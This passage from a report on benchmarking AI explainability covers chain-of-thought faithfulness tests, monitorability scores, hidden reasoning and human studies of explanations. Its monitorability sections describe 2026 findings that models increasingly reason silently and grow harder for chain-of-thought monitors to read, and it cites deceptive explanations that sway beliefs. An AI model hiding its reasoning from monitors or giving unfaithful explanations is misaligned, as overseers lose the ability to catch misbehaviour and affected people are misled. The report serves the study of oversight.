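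A low score is also ambiguous. The model may have noticed the inserted mistake and corrected it, which is usually good. It may also have been able to answer without the written working. If the task is to add two and two, cutting the working short wouldn't change the answer, even if the working accurately described how the model did the sum.

This matters more as models improve. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured the length of task that models can complete without any chain of thought, based on how long a person would take. They found that this length had doubled roughly every year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a larger jump in December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems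 that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested managed problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

Scores on editing tests could therefore fall simply because models need their written reasoning less. The fall would reflect a real loss, because readers would learn less about where the answers came from, but it would not show that the models' explanations had become less honest. Benchmark designers should therefore report scores separately for problems that a model can and can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

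Paraphrasing checks for information hidden in the wording. The tester rewords the chain of thought while keeping its apparent meaning, then sees whether the model does worse. If it does, the exact words may have carried information that a reader couldn't see. The tester also has to make sure the paraphrase didn't lose an important detail.

Researchers have also tried editing the model instead of the text. They make it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and check whether the answer changes. This avoids giving the model a damaged text that it might correct, but it requires access to the weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that the two approaches are related but asymmetric, so success at one doesn't guarantee equal success at the other.

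### Deleting the important words

Feature attribution produces numbers instead of sentences, so it needs a different test. The usual formulas come from ERASER, a benchmark that Jay DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. The tester takes the words that an explanation marks as important and measures how the model's probability for its original answer changes, first without those words and then with nothing else:

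comprehensiveness = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without the important words)

sufficiency = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | important words alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words that mattered should make the answer much less likely. It has low sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough to produce the answer. (The name is confusing, since a low number means that the words are sufficient.)

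Suppose the bank's model gives a 90% probability of rejection for the full application. One attribution method says that the words about income mattered most, and another says the postcode did:

| Words marked as important | Rejection without them | Rejection with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Postcode | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

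The postcode is the better explanation on both measures. An attribution that ranks every word has no natural cut-off, so testers can remove increasing shares of the top-ranked words and average the results.

Deletion can miss what drove a decision when the text gives the same information twice. If the application also includes the applicant's street, the model can still infer the neighborhood without the postcode. The probability of rejection might fall only to 0.89, for a comprehensiveness of 0.01, even though the neighborhood still drives the decision.

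Deletion also leaves fragments unlike anything the model may have seen in training. The probability it assigns to its answer might fall because an important fact is missing or because the text no longer makes sense. Matton and colleagues avoid much of this problem by having a language model write a natural version of the question with the fact changed. Tests that delete words also favor attribution methods that work by deleting words and observing the output.

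Even a perfect pair of scores covers only the influence of the words. Finding out whether accurate explanations help people takes separate experiments.

### What a reader can learn from a chain of thought

AI developers also test a related property, monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An important piece of evidence is the chain of thought, which another AI model usually checks for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), an influential position paper, called this a promising but imperfect safety method and warned that it might be fragile.

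Monitorability differs from faithfulness. *Lie to Me* notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors. For example, the bank's assistant might describe income and debt accurately but omit the postcode, and an auditor would then miss the discrimination. If the assistant mentioned the postcode but understated its importance, the auditor would at least know what to investigate.

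Guan and colleagues' release includes code for a monitorability score called g-mean². A g-mean is normally the geometric mean of two rates: the share of bad cases that a monitor flags and the share of harmless cases that it clears. Its square is their product. A monitor that flags 80% of the discriminatory rejections and clears 90% of the proper ones would score 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would score zero because it would clear none of the proper rejections.

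The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, because a more capable monitor can extract more information from the same text. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to also report "uplift", which is how much better a monitor performs when it can read the chain of thought and the model's actions than when it can read only the actions. If a monitor catches 60% of bad cases from the actions alone and 85% with the reasoning, the uplift is 25 points. If it already catches 95% from the actions, even a perfect chain of thought can add only five points. A small uplift may therefore mean either that the reasoning is uninformative or that the actions alone are enough to catch most bad cases.

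The 2026 results mostly point toward lower monitorability. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

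In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models performed better without a chain of thought when their base model was better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, as can training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

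They call both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can control its reasoning may not tend to misuse that control. The proxies measure a model's abilities, but an applicant or auditor needs to know what it did. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better tend to do more unwritten reasoning, and wants every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models.

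Researchers also have to rule out simpler explanations for a change in the scores, such as shorter reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests for this in models that run text through the same layers several times before producing each word. When the researchers increased the number of loops from four to eight, changes in reasoning length did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability. They had only 32 comparisons, though, so they could easily have missed a modest relationship.

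The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar et al., 2026) describes training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The method doesn't reward the model for satisfying a particular monitor, which lowers the risk that the model learns merely to pass the test. But text can predict an output without describing its cause. "I will reject this applicant because her income is too low" is highly informative about the rejection even when her postcode caused it.

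### Faithfulness benchmarks in 2026

Researchers have begun to turn these methods into benchmarks. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) cites FaithCoT-Bench, which Xu Shen and colleagues presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026. FaithCoT-Bench concerns the faithfulness of individual chains of thought, which is closer to what a rejected applicant needs than a model's average faithfulness.

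Harry Mayne and colleagues, working outside the companies that made the models, tested 18 leading models and found that the models' explanations of themselves help to predict how they will behave. This is a useful corrective to the hint experiments, which look for cases where explanations fail. An explanation can omit an important influence and still give a reader accurate information about the model.

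Developers have not settled on a common test. Davies and Bearman audited the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI published some results but measured faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind did not report such results systematically. All three reported uplift, but on different tasks and metrics, so readers can't use the figures to rank the companies' models.

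Davies and Bearman would rather specify what developers should disclose than require a particular test. They would let developers choose the best available method, partly because a fixed test is easier to game. This is sensible for tracking one developer's models over time, but it doesn't give a benchmark designer comparable scores. A benchmark needs fixed rules, so its designer would have to limit gaming in other ways, such as keeping the planted hints secret and replacing them regularly.

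### When the reasoning is hidden

Many tests of a chain of thought work only if the tester can read it. *Beyond Training* (2026) checked companies' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI let customers see summaries of its models' reasoning and a count of the hidden tokens, but not the raw text. Anthropic offered the full text, a model-written summary, or no reasoning, and some of its most capable models omitted the reasoning by default.

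Companies have some good reasons to withhold the raw text. Davies and Bearman point out that competitors could use it to train their own models, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But without the text, outsiders can't reproduce the developer's scores for it.

The restriction affects some tests much more than others:

| Test | What the tester needs | What remains possible if the raw reasoning is hidden |
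|---|---|---|
| Planting a hint | To change the question and read the explanation | Testing the final explanation or the summary |
| Changing a fact | The same, with many repeated runs | Testing the final explanation or the summary |
| Editing the chain of thought | To read and rewrite the raw reasoning, then let the model continue | Nothing equivalent |
| Deleting important words | The probability of each answer | The full test, if the company supplies probabilities or the tester estimates them from repeated runs |
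| Measuring monitorability | To show the reasoning to a monitor | A test of the summary and the model's actions |

A score based on a summary combines two possible faults, because the chain of thought may misreport the computation and the summary may misreport the chain of thought. Suppose that when model A uses a hint, its raw reasoning mentions this 60% of the time, and its summaries preserve 70% of those mentions. Readers of the summaries then see a mention in 42% of cases. Model B shows its raw reasoning, which mentions using the hint 50% of the time. B scores eight percentage points higher than A on the text that readers see, but ten points lower on raw reasoning. Either ranking is valid if the benchmark clearly labels which text it scored.

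When a company hides a model's raw reasoning, a benchmark would do better to publish a score for whatever explanation users see and state separately whether anyone outside the company has tested the raw reasoning. A score of zero for the hidden reasoning would treat a lack of evidence as proof of false explanations. Marking it "N/A" would reward companies for hiding the text, a weakness the Vector Institute's framework shares.

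Davies and Bearman describe a pilot assessment in which developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to raw chains of thought under agreed terms. They recommend similar access for other qualified evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. These groups could run the same tests on several companies' models, but the public couldn't repeat the tests and would have to trust the results.

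## Studies of whether explanations help people

Faithfulness experiments compare an explanation with the model that produced it, so they can't show whether the explanation helps anyone. A loan officer could read an accurate explanation of an AI system's recommendation and still approve the wrong applicants. To test whether explanations help, researchers have to give them to people and observe what those people do.

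### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is:

| Level | Example for the loan assistant | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users doing a real task ("application-grounded") | Loan officers decide applications with and without explanations | High, because experts' time is expensive and the experiment needs careful design | High |
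| Lay people doing a simplified task ("human-grounded") | Online volunteers predict what the assistant will decide about invented applicants | Moderate | Moderate |
| A proxy measure without people ("functionally grounded") | Software counts how many factors each explanation mentions | Low | Low, unless earlier experiments with people support the proxy |

Tests that delete words or edit a chain of thought belong in the last row. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that researchers would eventually record how well each explanation method helps with each real job, then use the results to find which cheap tests predict success in which jobs. But every combination of method and job would need its own expensive experiment.

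Most of the experiments below used students or online volunteers, so they're better evidence about the general public than about loan officers or doctors.

### Predicting what a model will do

In a simulation test, people try to predict a model's output. If they predict better after reading explanations, they have presumably learned something about how the model works.

For example, a volunteer sees 50 loan applications and the assistant's decision on each. The researcher then changes a detail in every application, and the volunteer predicts the new decisions. She gets 30 right. She then reads the assistant's explanations of its original decisions, predicts again, and gets 37 right:

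gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without = 37/50 − 30/50 = 14 percentage points

Some of the gain may come from practice. If a second volunteer goes through the applications twice without explanations and improves from 30 to 33, practice could account for six of the 14 points.

The test can also expose a false explanation. If the assistant attributes rejections to income when the postcode caused them, a volunteer's score may even fall after she reads its explanations. This works only if some of the altered applications have a different income or postcode.

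In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran simulation tests with 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 responses. The students predicted whether models would classify movie reviews as positive or negative, or people's incomes as above or below $50,000. Hase and Bansal used as many cases where the model was wrong as where it was right, so students couldn't do well just by working out the true answer.

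Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. Only two of the five explanation methods clearly improved their predictions in any test. LIME, a feature-attribution method, raised accuracy by 11.3 points for incomes (with a 95% margin of error of 8.8 points) but by only one point for reviews. A method that shows a similar known case raised it by 9.5 points when students predicted the effect of altering an input. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so about one would pass the usual threshold by chance even if no method worked. The margins of error are also wide, so the study could have missed moderate benefits from the other methods.

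An explanation can be hard to use when it doesn't cover what would happen without its key word, as one failure shows. A model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. Students then had to predict the model's rating after several words changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". Across all the methods, only seven of 13 predictions for this item were right.

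The same test works for language models. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers helped both people and AI judges predict the answers to altered questions. Without explanations, both tended to assume that the model would repeat its first answer. But the benefit varied with how the researchers altered the questions, so a benchmark designer's choice of alterations could make the same explanations look more or less helpful.

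Using only an AI judge makes the test much cheaper. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) did this with 1,204 pairs of reading-comprehension questions and three small open-weight models. A chain of thought raised the judge's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while a short justification written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4. Naming the most influential sentence in a stiff template added 10 to 17 points, but having a language model rewrite the attribution more fluently added only about 2.

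Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's chain of thought and had it predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent reader's answers. Without this control, a simulation test can score an explanation highly for teaching people about the subject, even if it taught them little about the model. Hong and Roth also leave open how closely an AI judge's predictions match human understanding.

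### Understanding without better decisions

Someone who can predict a model's output may still use the model badly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with or without a model's help. The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups, one of which had no model. The other four received the same predictions but differed in whether the model used two or eight features and whether people saw its formula or only its outputs.

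People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. However, they didn't follow those predictions noticeably more closely than other participants did, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Two of the apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the model's formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who couldn't, and the researchers suspected that the extra information overwhelmed them. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference essentially disappeared. A bank might likewise help its loan officers more by flagging odd applications than by showing them how the model works.

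Explanations can affect at least four outcomes, which people often confuse:

| Outcome | What a researcher could ask or observe |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does the loan officer rate the explanation as clear and helpful? |
| Trust | How confident is she that the recommendation is right? |
| Understanding | Can she predict what the assistant would recommend if the postcode changed? |
| Correct decisions | Does she accept the good recommendations and overrule the bad ones? |

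Trust is different from reliance, which is how often a person follows an AI's recommendations. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which changing the task affected how much people relied on an AI but not how much they said they trusted it.

Better understanding doesn't always change decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned feature attributions into short stories. The stories usually helped readers understand the model being explained much better, but didn't change how often they agreed with its decisions.

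### Accepting right and wrong answers

A useful explanation should make people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. In a 2021 study of teams of people and AI systems, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right, according to a summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

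Language models seem to have a similar effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer eight hard factual questions each with help from an AI. The researchers controlled whether its answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The last two columns of this table use their results to calculate what people's overall accuracy would be with a weak AI and a strong one:

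| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall, if the AI is right 50% of the time | Overall, if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

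Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Sources helped in both cases, even though people given sources without an explanation opened one only about 28% of the time.

Sources alone work better overall than explanations alone if the AI is right half the time, but explanations work better once it is right more than about 75% of the time. This calculation assumes that people treat a strong AI the same way as a weak one, which may not be true. Kim and colleagues also chose questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes were unusually hard to spot.

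People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People would lose this clue if a model wrote more consistent explanations for its wrong answers.

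Marusich and colleagues asked 320 participants to predict whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles meaningfully changed people's accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often, but in all the explanation groups much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down.

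This matches earlier work on other kinds of explanation. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions any more than the AI's prediction alone does.

### An experiment where explanations helped

The best counterexample is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which tested people on questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. People who saw only the AI's prediction answered 48.5% of questions correctly, while those who also saw a language model's explanation answered 72.5% correctly. Explanations increased how often people agreed with the AI's right answers, from 62.5% to 89.2%, and how often they corrected its wrong ones, from 27.5% to 47.5%.

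These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people with explanations did considerably better than the AI alone. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. Readers can't answer a factual question, such as what Brazil's population is, by reasoning alone. But this can't be the full explanation, because according to Marusich and colleagues, Bo and colleagues also used LSAT questions in 2025 and found that people helped by a language model were about 4% less accurate than the model alone.

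The loan officer is somewhere in between. She can check an applicant's income against the file, but she can't tell from it whether income drove the recommendation.

### Longer explanations and false ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effect of explanation length. Across two experiments, 301 people estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be right. In the second experiment, each participant saw some answers with long explanations, some with short ones, and some with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

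Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase.

The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information about likely mistakes that the usual explanations left out. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence, people's ratings became more accurate, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not.

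The models in this experiment (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, and newer ones may express doubt better. But a benchmark that rewards detailed explanations could still encourage developers to add words that raise users' confidence without improving their judgment.

Explanations can also persuade people of falsehoods. Danry and colleagues (2025), cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that a language model's deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than its honest ones did. Palod and colleagues report that in a study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues (2024), people who saw one response at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. A loan applicant also normally sees only one explanation, so she has nothing to compare it with.

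### Whether a popular explanation is a good one

If people gave higher ratings to explanations that helped them understand a system or make better decisions, a company could survey its users, find that most like its explanations, and reasonably conclude that its system is explainable.

Hase and Bansal had students rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. They found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions of that output. For movie reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a modest relationship is still possible.

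In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation raised people's average rating of the AI's justification from 2.6 to 5.5 out of 7 when the answer was right, and from 2.8 to 5.5 when it was wrong. Yet explanations for wrong answers made people less accurate.

Palod and colleagues compared ratings with decisions for several kinds of explanation. High-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. There were five groups of 25, and the AI was right on half of the questions:

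| What people saw | Explanations rated helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Not applicable | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full chain of thought | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

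The most popular kind of explanation, a one-sided argument for the answer, also led people to accept the most wrong answers. The full chain of thought was the least popular but tied for the most correct judgments. People judged 55.8% of answers correctly when they found a chain of thought helpful, compared with 66.7% when they didn't.

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments create false trust, but their figures support this only weakly. Showing the chain of thought left the acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and by that measure the group that saw no explanation did worst, at 47.3%. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 58.0% and 54.2% could easily be due to chance. The contrast between popularity and performance is more useful than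 the claim about false trust, but it also needs a larger experiment.

Explanations that people rate highly sometimes do help them. In the LSAT experiment, people rated the language model's explanations most favorably and also did best with them. Satisfaction also matters because few people will read an explanation they find tedious. But favorable ratings are too unreliable a sign of explainability for a benchmark to depend on them. A benchmark that did could even reward the wrong designs. According to *Is That Clear?*, features that make people stop and think can reduce their reliance on wrong answers, even though people rate these features less favorably.

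### What a benchmark would need

A benchmark that uses human outcomes would need a fixed task with a fixed share of wrong AI answers. Otherwise a change in that share could reverse the ranking, as it does for explanations and sources in Kim and colleagues' data. The benchmark should also report results for right and wrong answers separately, so that a buyer who expects a more accurate AI can recalculate the overall results.

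The task also has to depend on the quality the benchmark claims to measure. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean details that support an answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. Their experiment tests whether such details help people judge answers, which isn't quite the same as explainability. A better task for the loan assistant would be to show people 40 rejections, ten of them caused by the postcode, and ask them to identify those ten. Faithful explanations would make this easy, while convincing but false explanations that cite income would make it harder. The designer would first have to establish the real causes by experimenting on the model.

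The benchmark would also need to define its audience. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 46.7% of the time without an explanation and 58.9% of the time with the full chain of thought. For problems people said they could answer immediately, accuracy fell from 80.0% without an explanation to 63.6% with one. These subgroups are small, but an explanation could plausibly help a novice and distract an expert. The benchmark should label scores from online volunteers as such, and a bank would still need to test its own loan officers.

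Studies need a control group that sees the same AI answers without explanations. If people make 75% of their decisions correctly with explanations, that is an improvement if the control group gets 60% right, but a decline if it gets 80% right. For tests of understanding, a second control group could read another model's explanations, as the AI judge did in Hong and Roth's experiment, to show how much of the gain comes from learning about the subject matter.

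Finally, researchers would have to repeat the experiment as models change. Newer models had appeared by the time Marusich and colleagues finished collecting data. They compared the newer models' explanations with the ones they had used and didn't expect very different results, but that expectation isn't enough for a benchmark that ranks current models.

Repeating the study with volunteers would be relatively inexpensive. Marusich and colleagues put 40 people in each group and paid them $5 each. At that rate, testing all 79 models on GovTech's list with two groups per model would take 6,320 people and cost $31,600, plus the researchers' time. Recruiting loan officers instead would cost far more.

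However, the scores wouldn't distinguish between similar models. If each person makes 20 decisions and gets about 70% right, the measured benefit of one model's explanations has a margin of error of at least 4.5 percentage points. To show that one model's explanations help more than another's, their benefits would have to differ by more than about six points, or by even more if some participants are much better at the task than others.

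## Agreement among human raters and AI judges

Testing explanations on real decisions is slow, so researchers often ask people to rate them for clarity, completeness or usefulness instead. A benchmark could use such ratings, but only if a different panel would give roughly the same scores.

Cohen's kappa covers two raters, so studies with larger panels mostly use two other statistics. Krippendorff's alpha compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

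α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the rated items. Researchers read the ICC and Krippendorff's alpha on the same scale as kappa. They commonly call an ICC below 0.40 poor and consider an alpha below 0.67 too low to support conclusions.

### Ratings of explanations

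People have rated very different kinds of explanations. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that a model would have classed a mushroom as edible if it had smelled different. *SalKG* (2021) covers explanations that point to the facts behind a common-sense answer, *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020) accounts of why a claim is true or false, and *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) systems that explain their answers.

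Two other studies concern explanations of a subject rather than a model. In *Exploring LLM-Driven Explanations for Quantum Algorithms* (2024), people rated explanations of quantum algorithms, and in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), experts rated answers about company reports.

The table includes three more statistics. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to several raters, weighted kappa counts close ratings as partial agreement, and Kendall's W measures how similarly people rank things, on a scale from 0 to 1.

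| Study | Raters | Items and scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* | Annotators | Explanations of fact-checks, ranked | α = 0.26 for coverage, 0.18 for non-redundancy, −0.10 for non-contradiction, 0.32 overall |
| *SalKG* | Participants in user studies | Usefulness of coarse and fine explanations | Fleiss' κ = 0.21 and 0.13 |
| *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* | Participants in a user study | Ordered rating scales | Weighted κ = 0.42 for correctness, 0.33 for consistency, 0.30 for usefulness |
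| *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* | Five experts | Clarity of five models' answers | α from −0.07 to 0.11 |
| *Exploring LLM-Driven Explanations for Quantum Algorithms* | Reviewers | Rating scales | α = 0.47 in one evaluation, 0.90 in another |
| Liedeker and colleagues | 167 online volunteers | 85 explanations, five qualities, four-point scale | ICC low for single raters, modest for averages |
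| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | Study participants | Overall quality of several versions, ranked | W from 0.002 to 0.158 |

Most of these figures indicate poor agreement, though people agreed closely in the second quantum evaluation. Agreement also depends on the choice of examples. In *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), experts rated explanations of how a model classified pictures of birds, and they agreed moderately well about sparrows but considerably less about blackbirds.

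Some of the low figures exaggerate the disagreement. Four of the five financial experts gave every model an average clarity rating between 3.76 and 4.29. If nearly every answer deserves about a 4, there is little real variation for the raters to agree on, and alpha falls toward zero even when their ratings are close. A benchmark meant to test whether raters can recognize bad explanations should therefore include some.

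*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* defends its low agreement among raters by saying that it aimed to capture people's subjective ratings, including the noise. That is reasonable in a study of opinions, but a benchmark that ranks systems needs scores that depend less on who the raters were.

### Ratings of safety

Explainability would compare badly with the qualities that benchmarks already score if people agreed closely about those. For harm, they don't.

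In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score AI answers to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, addiction and other problems. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, published safety ratings of chatbot conversations from a large and deliberately varied panel. *GRASP* (2023) gives agreement figures for those ratings and for D3, a set of social-media posts rated by people for offensiveness. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) gives agreement figures for ratings of harm in multimodal content. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, compared two AI judges on refusals in the answers of 21 models.

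| Study | Judgment | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Severity of potential harm in 360 answers, five-point scale | Three psychiatrists | ICC = 0.19 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Likelihood of harm, same answers and scale | The same three | ICC = 0.16 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Clarity about the AI's limits, same answers and scale | The same three | ICC = 0.09 |
| *GRASP*, using DICES | Whether 350 conversations were safe | 104 people in the US | α from 0.15 to 0.22 within ethnic groups |
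| *GRASP*, using D3 | Whether 4,554 posts were offensive | 4,309 people in 21 countries | α from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions |
| *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* | Harm in multimodal content | People grouped by age, ethnicity and gender | 0.23 to 0.27 within groups |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Whether a model refused a harmless request | Two AI judges | κ = 0.85 |
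| Al Hasan and Biswas | Whether a model complied harmfully | Two AI judges | Correlation of 0.36 |

These studies use different statistics, so their results are only roughly comparable. People seem to agree about as little on harm as on the quality of explanations. Agreement on refusals is much higher, at least between AI judges, probably because a refusal is visible in the text, while harm is a matter of opinion.

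Bias is harder to compare because none of these studies reports a separate figure for it. The DICES safety rating includes several questions about unfair bias, and GovTech compares a model's outputs across groups statistically instead of using raters.

Low agreement is therefore a much better reason to ask human raters narrower questions about both harm and explainability than to leave out only explainability. Scorers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index only had to decide whether a company's statement met a written standard, and they reached a kappa of 0.67. Similarly, a rater could decide whether a loan explanation names a specific factor, which is easier than deciding whether it is "clear".

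### Vague rubrics and unequal expertise

Raters may disagree because the instructions don't define a term, which is the easiest kind of disagreement to fix. For example, one rater might call a loan explanation complete if it names the main factor, while another wants every factor listed.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators classified what feature attributions revealed about language models' mistakes. On one dataset, they initially agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases. After they discussed the categories, their agreement on this classification rose to 88.2%. With only 21 cases, the initial rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Discussion can also lead annotators to adopt each other's mistakes. Designers should write down any rules that come out of the discussion and test them on raters who didn't take part.

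Raters with different expertise may apply different standards even when they understand the instructions. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an ICC of about 0.06 and an alpha of about 0.01 for ratings of AI-generated explanations. It attributes the low agreement to experts, who were stricter than other raters but consistent with one another, and adds that 76% to 78% of ratings were within one point of each other. This last figure is weak evidence of agreement, because two people picking at random from three neighboring points on a scale would be within one point of each other 78% of the time.

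If experts are just stricter, they should still rank the explanations in the same order as other raters, which is easy to check. A similar pattern appeared in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), where raters scored simulated hearing consultations. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for exact scores was 0.57, but the correlations between pairs of raters, which ignore differences in strictness, ranged from about 0.57 to 0.92. A benchmark can correct for strictness by comparing each rater's scores with that rater's own average.

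Experts don't always deserve the final word, though. A loan applicant can judge better than an engineer whether she can follow the result of an attribution method, even if the engineer is the better judge of whether the method suits the model.

### Different values in the DICES data

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect instructions and equal training, because people want different things from an AI system. DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) was designed to study these disagreements.

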